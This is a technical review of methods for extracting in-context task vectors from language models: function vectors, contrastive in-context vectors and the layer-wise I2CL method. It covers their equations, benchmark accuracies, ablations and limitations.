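# Improved Methods for Extracting In-Context Task Vectors: Contrastive, Multi-Layer, Learned and Head-Weighted

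## What is an in-context task vector, and what do the first recipes miss?

An in-context task vector is a list of a few thousand numbers that can be inserted into a language model's internal activations to make it perform a task, in place of worked examples in the prompt. Large language models can perform a new task from such examples with no change to their weights, which is called in-context learning (ICL). For example, a capable model given "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Peru →" will usually continue with "Lima", although the prompt never mentions capitals. Given only "Peru →", it may well continue with another country or a sentence about Peru. Each input-output pair in the prompt is a demonstration. A few-shot prompt has a handful of demonstrations, a many-shot prompt has dozens to thousands, and a zero-shot prompt has none.

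Capturing the effect of the demonstrations in a vector could save compute and memory. Otherwise, the model has to process the demonstrations again for every new query or keep their activations in memory. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, point out that both burdens grow with the length of the prompt. Such a vector is also of scientific interest. If a single vector can replace the demonstrations, then the task exists in a compact form somewhere in the computation, and researchers can study where it is and what it contains.

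### One prompt, layer by layer

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Suppose that each country, city and arrow in the example is one token. For every token the model holds a vector, the hidden state, and revises it in a series of layers. LLaMA 7B, a model that appears in the early experiments, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the revision in one line:

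$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^{l}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{l}$ is the output of the layer's attention heads, and $f_i^{l}$ is the output of a feed-forward network. Each layer adds to the state it receives, and the running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In the example, the final hidden state at the last arrow must therefore give "Lima" a high probability.

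Attention heads bring information from "France → Paris" to the last arrow. The feed-forward network cannot, because it works on one position at a time. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes each head as taking input from the residual stream at the current and earlier positions, weighting those positions, and adding the result to the residual stream at the current one. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, has 16 heads in each of its 28 layers, or 448 in all. Because the heads' outputs are added together, an experimenter can record or replace one head's contribution and leave the rest alone.

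So whatever the last arrow's state holds about the demonstrations came through attention heads, which suggests looking for the task either in the state itself or in what the heads contribute to it. Two groups working independently published methods in 2023, one for each approach.

### Replacing the state at one layer

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that ICL divides into two steps. The early layers compute a vector $\theta$ from the demonstrations $S$, and the later layers apply it to the query $x$:

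$$T([S,x]) = f(x;\theta), \qquad \theta = \mathcal{A}(S)$$

$T([S,x])$ is the model's output on the full prompt. An ordinary run does not separate the two steps. Attention can mix information from the query into $\theta$ as it forms at the last arrow, and the later layers can still attend to the demonstrations as they apply $\theta$.

Their procedure removes both leaks. They run the model on the demonstrations followed by a dummy query, say "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Chile →", and store the last arrow's hidden state after layer $L$ as the task vector. They then run the model on "Peru →" alone, replace the arrow's hidden state at layer $L$ with the stored one, and let the remaining layers run as usual. If the model outputs "Lima", the answer came from the stored vector and the query, since this second prompt contains no demonstrations. They also tried blocking attention to the query instead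 of using a dummy query, but that worked poorly. They chose $L$ by testing the layers on a development set.

Hendel and colleagues tested the procedure on 18 simple tasks with one-token answers, using seven models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. It kept around 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary ICL, while models given neither demonstrations nor the vector reached only 10–20%. On the countries and capitals task, GPT-J's accuracy was 19% without demonstrations, 72% with the vector and 80% with the full prompt.

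Two further checks are evidence that the vector encodes a specific task. In the first, the experimenters gave the model demonstrations of one task and injected the vector of another. When the demonstrations called for the last item of a list and the vector was for the first item, the model gave the first item 78% of the time. In the second, they decoded vectors into vocabulary tokens. The top ten tokens for LLaMA 13B's country-to-capital vector included "capital" and "cities", neither of which appeared in the prompt.

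The name "task vector" comes from Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues, who coined it for directions in the space of a model's weights rather than its activations. Hendel and colleagues used the state from a single prompt, but researchers now usually average the arrow token's state over many few-shot prompts, as Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*. This mean-activation recipe then inserts the average at one layer.

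### Summing the heads that carry the task

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) first averaged the last token's hidden state over a set of antonym prompts and added this mean to GPT-J's state at layer 12 on a zero-shot prompt. The model then produced antonyms with 24.3% accuracy. This showed that the average contained some information about the task, and they then looked for a cleaner version of it in the model's attention heads.

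For each head $j$ in layer $\ell$, they first compute the mean output $\bar a_{\ell j}^{t}$ at the last token, over 100 ten-shot prompts for task $t$. Next they build corrupted prompts $\tilde p$ in which the outputs are shuffled among the inputs ("France → Tokyo, Japan → Paris"), so that the demonstrations no longer show a consistent rule. They run the model on a corrupted prompt, replace the output of one head with its stored mean, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer $y$ rises:

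$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j}) = P(y \mid \tilde p,\; a_{\ell j} := \bar a_{\ell j}^{t}) - P(y \mid \tilde p)$$

This is the causal indirect effect, a quantity from causal mediation analysis, which estimates how far a cause works through a given intermediate part. Averaging it over corrupted prompts and over tasks gives every head one score. The function vector is the sum of the mean outputs of the top-scoring heads, the set $\mathcal{A}$:

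$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell,j)\in\mathcal{A}} \bar a_{\ell j}^{t}$$

The set contains 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads, mostly in the early-middle layers. For the larger Llama 2 70B, it contains 100. The set stays the same for every task and only the averages change. To use the vector, Todd and colleagues add it to the last token's hidden state about a third of the way up the model, which is layer 9 in GPT-J.

On zero-shot prompts for six tasks, the function vector raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% and Llama 2 70B's from 8.2% to 83.8%. The plain layer average raised GPT-J's to only 9.5%. On 34 other tasks, GPT-J reached 46.1% with the function vector and Llama 2 70B reached 74.2%. Accuracy varied a lot by task, with GPT-J getting 83.2% on capitals and 19.7% on turning present-tense verbs into the past tense.

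The layer average does surprisingly badly here, given that a stored state did so well for Hendel and colleagues, partly on the same model. The comparison is loose because the papers use different word lists and prompts, but they also inject the state differently. Hendel and colleagues replace the arrow's state, whereas Todd and colleagues add a whole average state to the existing one, and the sum may be unlike anything the later layers normally receive. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) puts both recipes into one notation, which shows that replacing a state amounts to adding the *difference* between the few-shot state and the zero-shot state.

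### How much of the gap does a vector close?

The headline figures above are hard to set side by side. "80–90% of the accuracy of ICL" is a ratio of two accuracies, and a ratio flatters a method wherever the model already does well without help. The function-vector figures count only queries that the model answers correctly with ten demonstrations, so for them few-shot accuracy is 100% by construction. (Dropping this filter changed the results little.)

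A fairer yardstick is the share of the gap between zero-shot and few-shot accuracy that a method closes:

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{method accuracy} - \text{zero-shot accuracy}}{\text{few-shot accuracy} - \text{zero-shot accuracy}}$$

Suppose a model scores 60% zero-shot, 80% few-shot and 75% with a vector. The vector closes 15 of the 20 points between zero-shot and few-shot, so the recovered share is 75%. The plain ratio, 75/80, is 94%, but the model would get 75% on that scale without any vector (60/80). Measured by recovered share, the function vector closed about 55% of the gap on GPT-J and about 82% on Llama 2 70B.

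The recovered share can exceed 100% because the vector can score higher than few-shot prompting. On capitals with LLaMA 7B, Hendel and colleagues recorded 28% accuracy zero-shot, 80% few-shot and 82% with the vector, a recovered share of 104%.

The recovered share is unstable when the gap between zero-shot and few-shot accuracy is small. On picking the first item of a list, LLaMA 30B scored 96% zero-shot, 98% with the vector and 100% few-shot. The recovered share is 50%, but a shift of two points in the vector's accuracy would change it to 0% or 100%. The share is meaningless when demonstrations lower accuracy. In *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (Xiong, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.2 3B scored 26.26% on a set of hard science questions without demonstrations, 24.24% with eight of them, and 25.76% with the vector of Hendel and colleagues. The formula gives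 a recovered share of 25%, even though the vector lowered accuracy by half a point. A recovered share should therefore be reported with the accuracies used to calculate it.

### Where the first recipes fall short

Even on simple tasks, the original recipes can be much less accurate than ten-shot prompting. In *Soft Head Selection for Injecting ICL-Derived Task Embeddings*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 57 tasks from the public repository of Todd and colleagues. They measured 59% accuracy for the replaced state and 33% for the function vector, against 77% for ten-shot prompting. Four features of the recipes seem responsible, and most later work addresses one or more of them.

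The choice of layer strongly affects how well a task vector works. Hendel and colleagues found that accuracy peaks at an intermediate layer and falls on either side. *One Task Vector is not Enough* (Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina, 2025) found the same pattern at a larger scale. It built a collection of 3,096 tasks from a set of everyday instructions, tested every layer of Llama 3 8B on 1,000 of them, and used another language model to grade the answers. The average score peaked near layer 15. Classification and conversion tasks improved sharply there, but editing and description tasks scored about the same at every layer, so choosing a different layer would not have helped them. Yang and colleagues report that both original recipes degrade severely past a certain depth. Even when a good layer exists, researchers have to search for it separately in each model.

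The function vector avoids part of this problem, but it scores heads one at a time, and Yang and colleagues object that this neglects how heads interact. For example, two heads that carry the same signal would both score well, so the sum would count that signal twice. The sum would also leave out heads that work only in combination, because each would score near zero on its own. When Park and colleagues replaced the outputs of randomly chosen heads with outputs recorded from ten-shot prompts, they found that accuracy depended heavily on which heads were chosen. Todd and colleagues also average the scores over all tasks, which rules out a head that matters only for translation.

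Both recipes insert their vector at a single token and a single layer, which suits a one-word answer better than a long one. Tikhonov and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B descriptions of cars and asked for a structured record with the colour, city and model. A vector inserted in the usual place, before the answer begins, had almost no effect. The average probability of the correct colour was 0.02 with or without it. Inserting a matching state from the last demonstration at each step of the output raised that probability to 0.61. They interpret this to mean that a compound task has several vectors, one for each part, and that each appears close to where the model uses it.

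Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue for a related limit in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, using simplified transformers. In their analysis, an injected task vector acts like one demonstration blended from all the originals, and a model that learns from that single demonstration can represent only rank-one mappings, a narrow class. They constructed one-to-one mappings outside that class and confirmed that task vectors fail on them in real language models. Injecting several vectors into few-shot prompts improved results.

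Copying the same vector into more places can reduce accuracy. When Yang and colleagues inserted a copy of the function vector at every fourth layer of Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy over seven tasks fell from 37.3% to 6.1%. More insertion points seem to require vectors made for those points.

Finally, a vector taken from few-shot activations can hardly be better than those activations. Todd and colleagues guard against this by averaging only over prompts that the model answers correctly, but few such prompts exist for a task the model seldom gets right. When asked to name the previous letter of the alphabet, LLaMA 13B scored only 50% with demonstrations and 34% with the vector of Hendel and colleagues. Yang and colleagues treat this dependence on the activations as the main argument for training the vector instead of extracting it.

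### The choices that later methods make

Most of the methods that followed differ mainly in where the vector comes from, where it is inserted, what is fitted, and whether the vector varies with the query.

The source can be a hidden state or a set of head outputs, as in 2023, or a difference between two activations. Yang and colleagues use no recorded activation. They start from the correct answers and find a vector by gradient descent, the process of small repeated corrections that is also used to train models. The original place was the last token at one layer, but many methods now use several tokens, every layer, or individual heads within the layers.

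A fair comparison depends more on what each method fits. Hendel and colleagues, who replace a state, need a development set only to pick the layer. *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, by Saglam, Hu and colleagues, also sums heads but trains the weight of each head in the sum. Park and colleagues also leave the recorded activations unchanged, and train one number between 0 and 1 per head that sets how far the recording replaces the head's own output. For Llama 3.1 8B, this is about a thousand numbers, compared with a few thousand for a trained vector. All of this fitting uses calibration examples, which are labelled or unlabelled queries beyond the demonstrations in the prompt. A method that has used hundreds of them has had more information than the eight- or ten-shot prompt it is measured against.

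The original recipes insert the same vector whether the query is "Peru" or "Norway". Kwon and colleagues instead fit a matrix that computes a correction from each query's hidden state. Xiong and colleagues store fixed numbers for each head, but some of these multiply the head's current output, so the size and direction of the change still depend on the query.

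## What do vectors built from contrasting pairs add?

Both recipes from 2023 record the model's activations while it reads a few-shot prompt. *In-context Vectors* (Sheng Liu, Haotian Ye and colleagues, 2023) instead builds an in-context vector (ICV) from the two sides of each demonstration, which the model reads separately. If the task is to remove abuse from comments, one side might be "Shut up, that's a stupid idea" and the other "I don't think that would work". The vector should capture what changes between the two.

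### From pairs to a vector

The model reads each text on its own, and the experimenter records the last token's hidden state at every layer. Joined end to end, these states form one long vector $h(x)$. For LLaMA 7B it has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers. A demonstration with input $x_i$ and output $y_i$ then gives the difference

$$\Delta_i = h(y_i) - h(x_i)$$

The last token's state reflects a comment's topic and grammar as well as its tone. A good rewrite keeps the topic and much of the grammar, so subtracting one text's state from the other's should cancel most of what they share and leave the change in tone. Todd and colleagues tried a layer average without this subtraction.

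The next step looks for one direction that accounts for as much of the differences as possible. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fractional Reasoning via Latent Steering Vectors Improves Inference Time Compute*, a later paper from the same group, write the search over $m$ pairs as

$$v = \arg\max_{\lVert v\rVert = 1} \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \left(v^\top \Delta_i\right)^2$$

The product $v^\top \Delta_i$ measures how far a difference extends along $v$. The solution is the first principal component of the differences. Because the formula squares the product, $v$ and $-v$ score equally, so the formula alone doesn't determine whether the vector points toward "more polite" or "more rude". To choose the sign, *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering models with vectors, compares the average positions of the two sides along $v$ and flips the vector if the desired side is lower.

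To use the ICV, the experimenter cuts $v$ back into one piece per layer and adds each piece to every token's hidden state $h_t$ at that layer:

$$\tilde h_t = (h_t + \alpha v)\cdot\frac{\lVert h_t\rVert}{\lVert h_t + \alpha v\rVert}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. The fraction restores the state's original length, so that later layers do not receive unusually large inputs.

Why should adding a vector stand in for demonstrations at all? Peng, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *LIVE*, a paper on answering questions about images, derive the reason from the attention formula. When a query token attends to the demonstrations $D$ and the query $x$ together, the result is a weighted average:

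$$\text{Attn}(D, x) = (1-\mu)\,\text{Attn}(x) + \mu\,\text{Attn}(D)$$

Here $\mu$ is the share of attention that goes to the demonstrations, which therefore shift the output the token would have had without them. Both $\mu$ and $\text{Attn}(D)$ depend on the attending token, so a constant vector can only approximate this shift.

### Mean difference or principal component?

A simpler way to combine the differences is to average them, but the average and the principal component can point in completely different directions. For example, states could have two dimensions, with the first number measuring politeness and the second measuring length. If one rewrite makes a comment politer by 1 and longer by 3, and another makes it politer by 1 and shorter by 3, the differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3).

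Their mean is (1, 0), which is pure politeness. The average squared extent is 1 along the politeness axis and 9 along the length axis, so the principal component is (0, 1), which is pure length. Adding that vector would not make a comment politer. The sign check would not help, because the changes in length average to zero.

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, make the general case for the mean. They look for the fixed vector $v$ that brings each undesired state closest to its desired partner, measured by average squared distance. Writing $\bar\Delta$ for the mean difference, that distance splits into two parts:

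$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \Delta - v\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert \Delta - \bar\Delta\rVert^2 + \lVert \bar\Delta - v\rVert^2$$

Only the second part depends on $v$, and it is zero when $v = \bar\Delta$. The mean difference is therefore optimal by this measure, although closer hidden states do not guarantee better text.

Their criticism of the principal component applies only partly to the ICV formula above. Im and Li define the component by variance, which means subtracting the mean difference first. If every pair differed by exactly the same vector, this subtraction would leave nothing, and the component would be undefined. The ICV formula does not subtract the mean, so it would recover the shared direction. With differences of (3, 1) and (3, −1), it gives the politeness direction, while the variance version still gives length. The ICV formula gives the wrong direction when the irrelevant changes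 are larger than the shared one.

Im and Li steered a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model at layer 13, using two-option questions about seven behaviours such as refusal and wealth seeking. The mean difference gave higher accuracy than the principal component of the differences on all seven, averaging 75% against 53%, where guessing would give 50%. But a vector fitted to move undesired states can push good ones too far. On survival-instinct questions that the model already leaned towards answering correctly, the mean difference lowered the probability of the right answer by 53 percentage points.

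The mean is probably the safer default, but the principal component does not always fail to capture the task. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) compared mean differences with the first principal component of the activations. In one test of sentiment, the two vectors were about 123 degrees apart, yet their effects on behaviour differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. This suggests that many directions can produce similar behaviour, though it does not show that either vector worked well. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) took mean vectors recorded from answers and removed the part along a principal component of differences. This consistently weakened steering, so the component held something useful in that setting.

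### Detoxification

Liu, Ye and colleagues designed the ICV to change how a text reads. Their tasks included detoxification and text formatting. For rewriting, they appended "Paraphrase:" to the input.

*Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (Chytas and Singh, 2026) reports toxicity and ROUGE scores for the ICV on ParaDetox, a collection of toxic sentences with clean rewrites. Lower toxicity is better. ROUGE measures word overlap, and the paper uses it to check text quality.

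| Method, on Llama 2 7B | Toxicity | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.6 | 73.2 |
| Demonstrations in the prompt | 66.8 | 74.2 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 49.9 | 57.3 |
| ICV | 39.5 | 66.0 |
| Subtracting the average toxic state | 37.7 | 61.3 |

The ICV lowered toxicity by 32 points, whereas demonstrations lowered it by only 5. This recovered share of about 670% suggests that the ICV does more than reproduce the demonstrations' effect. Its strength setting lets the experimenter push the model further towards clean language than the demonstrations would. The output also lost some of the original wording, as ROUGE fell by 7 points.

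The last row raises doubts about how much the pairs contributed. Chytas and Singh averaged the layer-16 states of toxic text and subtracted the result from every token at that layer, without using any clean rewrites. Toxicity fell slightly further than with the ICV, but ROUGE was almost 5 points lower. Subtracting a smaller multiple of the average would probably have preserved more of the text, so these figures don't show which method better balances reducing toxicity with preserving the text. They do show that toxicity can be reduced this far without contrasting pairs.

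### In-context vectors against function vectors

Function vectors had done well on tasks such as naming capitals, which are very different from detoxification. In *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024) tested function vectors and vectors built from contrasting pairs on both kinds of task, mainly with Llama 2 Chat 7B. Their functional tasks were antonyms, synonyms, capitals and capitalising a word, and they scored the first word of each answer. Their behavioural tasks were detoxification and turning a negative review positive, which they scored with trained classifiers. They left out the "Paraphrase:" instruction so that the prompt would not contribute to the vector's measured effect.

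The function vector came from 20 attention heads and went into layer 11. The ICV went into every layer and token. Brumley and colleagues searched over strengths and numbers of demonstrations to find the best ICV for each task, but did not tune the function vector in the same way. (Their attempts to vary its strength produced incoherent text.)

Despite that advantage for the ICV, the function vector performed much better on every functional task, whether the prompts were zero-shot, had shuffled answers or placed the query in an ordinary sentence. The ICV usually improved on the unassisted model in the zero-shot tests, but its effect on some tasks nearly disappeared in ordinary sentences.

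The order reversed on both behavioural tasks. The function vector even made reviews less likely to come out positive. ICV results on reviews varied greatly depending on which demonstrations were used to build the vector, even when the number of demonstrations and the strength stayed the same.

Brumley and colleagues explain the function vector's results by the heads it depends on. For each task, they added up the causal indirect effects of the 20 most influential heads. The total was high for capitals and low for detoxification, and it closely tracked how well the function vector worked. The capitals task seems to depend on a few heads, while politeness does not depend on such a small set. The function vector's weakness was also partly due to where it was added. Moving it to a later middle layer raised average behavioural performance by about 10%, and adding it at two middle layers raised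 performance by up to 21%. The ICV always got worse when it was added at fewer layers.

The ICV's accuracy depended heavily on how the experimenters wrote the pairs. With plain input-output pairs, it scored 25.9% on capitalisation, below the 28.8% the model scored without help. The experimenters then put both sides in a question-and-answer format, with a random string as the answer on one side and the correct answer on the other. Accuracy rose to 66.5%, still far below the function vector's 97.1%.

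The same format severely reduced fluency on the behavioural tasks. Brumley and colleagues measured fluency by the entropy of short word sequences, which falls when text repeats itself. On reviews, the ICV raised the share of positive outputs from 23.8% to 86.5%, but entropy fell from 3.52 to 2.37. The actual results were worse, because they graded only outputs with an entropy above 2.0. One "detoxified" reply, from the model Pythia 6.9B, repeated only the answer label and line breaks, so the vector had evidently encoded the template as well as the task.

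The main behavioural results therefore use plain pairs, which steered the model somewhat less but kept the text much more fluent. Even with plain pairs, the output degenerated when the steering strength was too high, and the highest safe strength varied widely between tasks. An accuracy or toxicity figure for an ICV is of little use without a check that the text still makes sense.

### A failure in small trained models

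Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, tried the principal-component method on a task they could control completely. They trained small transformers from scratch on linear regression. Each prompt listed inputs $x$ with outputs $y = w^\top x$, and the unseen weights $w$ defined the task. The main model had three layers and hidden states of 64 numbers.

They first took the difference between a single layer's states with and without demonstrations. With one of three input formats, the model predicted better than chance using either this difference or its principal component. With the other two formats, which placed an extra token between each input and output, no extraction method worked. When they instead joined the states of all layers before finding the principal component, as the ICV does, the predictions were close to random.

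A likely explanation is that large changes in one layer can hide the task information in another when the layers are joined into one vector. The principal component follows the largest changes, whichever layer they occur in. In the three-layer model, the task information was mainly in the second layer, so if the states varied more in another layer for unrelated reasons, the component would follow that variation instead. Yang, Lin and colleagues did not test this. They point out that the ICV was built for natural-language alignment tasks and for pairs that the model reads separately, while their models read all the examples in one prompt. The result shows that the method can miss task information that is present in the model's states, but it is weak evidence about large language models.

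### Which tasks suit a contrast?

The contrast works best when every input needs roughly the same change. A rude comment about coffee and a rude comment about politics both need a gentler tone, so the differences between each comment and its gentler version should have much in common. Using 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour and personality, Braun (2025) found in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that mean-difference vectors steered more reliably when the individual differences pointed in similar directions. Experimenters can therefore measure this agreement as a quick check before using the vector.

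The method can fail on antonyms. If one demonstration is "hot → cold" and another is "cold → hot", and the model reads each word separately, the second difference is the reverse of the first, so their mean is zero. The principal component is the line between hot and cold, which doesn't show how to find the opposite of "tall". The examples share an operation, but the change it makes depends on the word. Contrasting a correct answer with a random one avoids the cancellation, which may be why Brumley and colleagues found that format better for functional tasks.

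The method can suit a way of answering even when the answers differ. Liu, Chen and colleagues contrasted an instruction to reason step by step with one to answer directly, and applied the resulting vector at 20 strengths. Taking the most common answer across these strengths raised Llama 3.1 8B's average on three mathematics and science benchmarks to 56.0%, from 52.6% with ordinary sampling. The gain came from varying the strength, so it does not show that any single strength would have done as well.

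The ICV works much less well on tasks that mix different kinds of questions. Peng and colleagues applied it to IDEFICS-9B, a model that takes both images and text, by contrasting each question with the same question plus its answer. On the VQAv2 benchmark, the ICV raised accuracy from 29.3% to 34.8%. Using 32 demonstrations raised it to 56.2%, so the ICV recovered 20% of that gain. On OKVQA, which requires outside knowledge, accuracy stayed at 30.6% with the ICV but rose to 48.5% with demonstrations. One question may require counting and the next naming an object, so there is little reason to expect the difference vectors they produce to share a direction.

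## Does it help to inject the demonstrations' effect at every layer?

The ICV already goes into every layer, but a single setting controls its strength across all of them, and the principal component fixes each layer's share. I2CL, the method introduced in *Implicit In-context Learning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024), gives each layer its own settings and fits them to the demonstrations.

### How I2CL works

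The model reads each demonstration on its own, for example "Review: A dull film. Sentiment: negative". At every layer, the experimenter records two vectors at the last token: the attention output $a^l$ and the feed-forward output $f^l$. Averaging over the $N$ demonstrations gives

$$\bar a^{\,l} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i^{\,l}, \qquad \bar f^{\,l} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i^{\,l}$$

These averages make up the context vector. For Llama 2 7B, it has 2 × 32 × 4,096 = 262,144 numbers, however long the demonstrations are. An ordinary few-shot prompt needs that much memory for every token, so a 1,000-token prompt takes a thousand times as much. The order of the demonstrations cannot change the vector, because an average is the same in any order.

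I2CL then blends the stored outputs with each layer's own, at every token $t$ of the query:

$$h_t^{l} = h_t^{l-1} + \left(\lambda_a^{l}\,\bar a^{\,l} + \beta_a^{l}\, a_t^{l}\right) + \left(\lambda_f^{l}\,\bar f^{\,l} + \beta_f^{l}\, f_t^{l}\right)$$

Each $\lambda$ sets how much of the stored output to add, and each $\beta$ sets how much of the model's own output to keep. With every $\lambda$ at 0 and every $\beta$ at 1, the model runs as it would zero-shot. Each layer has four coefficients, so a 32-layer model has 128.

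Li and colleagues start with $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1$ and adjust the coefficients by gradient descent. The model receives the input of each demonstration as if it were a new query, and the coefficients change so as to make the correct label more probable:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \bar a, \bar f, \lambda, \beta)$$

This calibration makes 100 passes over the demonstrations and takes one to two minutes on a single A100 graphics processor. It needs no other examples, which is convenient but means the coefficients could fit the quirks of a few dozen texts.

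To guard against this, Li and colleagues add random noise to the hidden state during calibration, once after the attention step and once after the feed-forward step of each layer:

$$h \leftarrow h + \gamma \lVert h\rVert\, \eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

They set $\gamma$ to 0.001. A random vector $\eta$ with 4,096 entries has a length of about 64, so the noise added each time is about 6% of the hidden state's length. Calibrating without noise lowered average accuracy on Llama 2 7B from 75.1% to 72.2%. With ten times as much noise, accuracy was 40.5%, below the model's zero-shot accuracy of 58.1%.

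### Accuracy and cost

Li and colleagues tested I2CL on nine text-classification tasks, which included sentiment, news topics, question types and hate speech. They used five demonstrations per class, or one per class for a task with 14 classes, and averaged over five random draws. The results for Llama 2 7B were:

| Method | Average accuracy | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 58.1% | 0% |
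| ICV, strength tuned by hand for each task | 64.4% | 35% |
| Replaced state at the best layer | 66.2% | 44% |
| I2CL | 75.1% | 93% |
| Few-shot | 76.4% | 100% |

The average makes I2CL look closer to few-shot prompting than it was on most tasks. I2CL scored lower on seven of the nine, including emotion classification, where it reached 63.7% against 75.5%. One task, classifying sentences as subjective or objective, narrows the average gap. Few-shot prompting scored 52.6% on it, little better than guessing, while I2CL scored 73.8%. Without that task, the recovered share falls to 80%.

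On GPT-J, I2CL and few-shot prompting both averaged 68.1%, and on Llama 3 8B both averaged 72.2%. (The paper reports about 81% for Llama 3 8B because it divided the sum of nine scores by eight.) On the smaller GPT-2 XL, I2CL reached 61.6%, while few-shot prompting raised accuracy only from 55.1% to 57.2%.

I2CL probably beats the few-shot prompt it is meant to replace because its calibration is a form of training, with the correct labels as the target. Li and colleagues made up a task with three kinds of input (random strings, special characters and numbers) and the labels A, B and C. Few-shot prompting scored 66.2% on it and I2CL scored 86.5%. They also applied I2CL with the demonstrations still in the prompt. This averaged 82.0% over eight tasks, compared with 75.2% for the prompt alone, so the injection added something the model had not picked up from the examples.

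The rule that links inputs to labels seems to be stored more in the coefficients than in the context vector. Giving the demonstrations random labels while recording the context vector made little difference, but using random labels during calibration ruined the method. The first result makes sense if a demonstration's activations are roughly the sum of a part due to the text and a part due to the label, because mixing up the labels would then leave the average almost unchanged. The coefficients also work with context vectors from new demonstrations of the same task, so one calibration per task is enough.

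I2CL queries take about as long as zero-shot ones. Kwon and colleagues timed Llama 3.1 8B at 0.022 seconds per query zero-shot, 0.025 with I2CL and 0.224 with 30 demonstrations in the prompt. I2CL therefore saves about 0.2 seconds per query over the 30-demonstration prompt, which would make up for a calibration of one to two minutes after roughly 300 to 600 queries.

### What happens when parts are removed?

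Li and colleagues repeated the Llama 2 7B tests with parts of the method removed. For each row below, they changed one thing and recalibrated the rest.

| What the experimenter injects, and where | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full I2CL | 75.1% |
| First third of the layers only | 58.2% |
| Middle third only | 64.1% |
| Last third only | 64.0% |
| Attention outputs only | 67.0% |
| Feed-forward outputs only | 70.3% |
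| Last token only | 66.8% |
| Positive $\lambda$ only, with $\beta$ fixed at 1 | 63.6% |

The layer results are the most direct evidence for injecting at every layer. Injecting into each third of the layers separately gained 0.1, 5.9 and 5.9 points over zero-shot, which adds up to about 12. Injecting into all three together gained 17. Part of the extra gain may come from fitting three times as many coefficients.

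The method in the last row resembles the ICV in that it can only add the stored vector, and their accuracies are similar. Freeing the coefficients raised accuracy by more than 11 points. The calibrated coefficients fluctuate from layer to layer, and some are negative, so the best setting removes part of the stored output at those layers.

However, calibration does not always find good values for $\lambda$ and $\beta$. When Li and colleagues replaced the context vector with random noise and calibrated as usual, accuracy was 34.6%, even though setting every $\lambda$ to 0 and every $\beta$ to 1 would have preserved the zero-shot accuracy of 58.1%.

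### Default and calibrated coefficients

Kwon and colleagues wanted to compare methods that need no gradient descent, so in their main tests they left I2CL at its starting values of 0.1 and 1. In an appendix, they reran it with the original tuning and 30 demonstrations on eight of the nine tasks, leaving out the emotion dataset because it is no longer public.

| Model | Zero-shot | I2CL, default | I2CL, calibrated | Few-shot | Recovered share, default → calibrated |
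|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 60.4% | 62.6% | 77.3% | 75.9% | 14% → 108% |
| Llama 2 13B | 59.2% | 60.4% | 80.5% | 83.0% | 5% → 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 66.4% | 71.8% | 82.7% | 15% → 44% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.2% | 62.9% | 68.8% | 84.7% | 18% → 40% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 69.7% | 70.8% | 72.1% | 85.8% | 7% → 15% |

(The eight calibrated scores for Qwen 3 8B actually average 74.0%, which would make its recovered share 27%.)

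With default coefficients, I2CL gains only one to five points over zero-shot, so those figures don't represent the accuracy of the method that Li and colleagues proposed. On the two Llama 2 models, nearly all of the benefit comes from calibration. The 7B result also confirms the original one, as Li and colleagues' scores average 76.6% on the same eight tasks.

Calibration helps the newer models much less, and on some tasks it hurts them. On Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered accuracy at detecting hate speech from 62.2% to 50.1%, no better than chance.

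This seems to contradict the earlier finding that I2CL matched few-shot prompting on Llama 3 8B. On the eight shared tasks, Li and colleagues' results for Llama 3 8B average 74.6% with I2CL and 74.7% with few-shot prompting, while Kwon and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B average 71.8% and 82.7%. Most of the difference is in the few-shot scores, which are eight points higher in Kwon and colleagues' study. The models and numbers of demonstrations differ slightly, and neither study isolates the cause.

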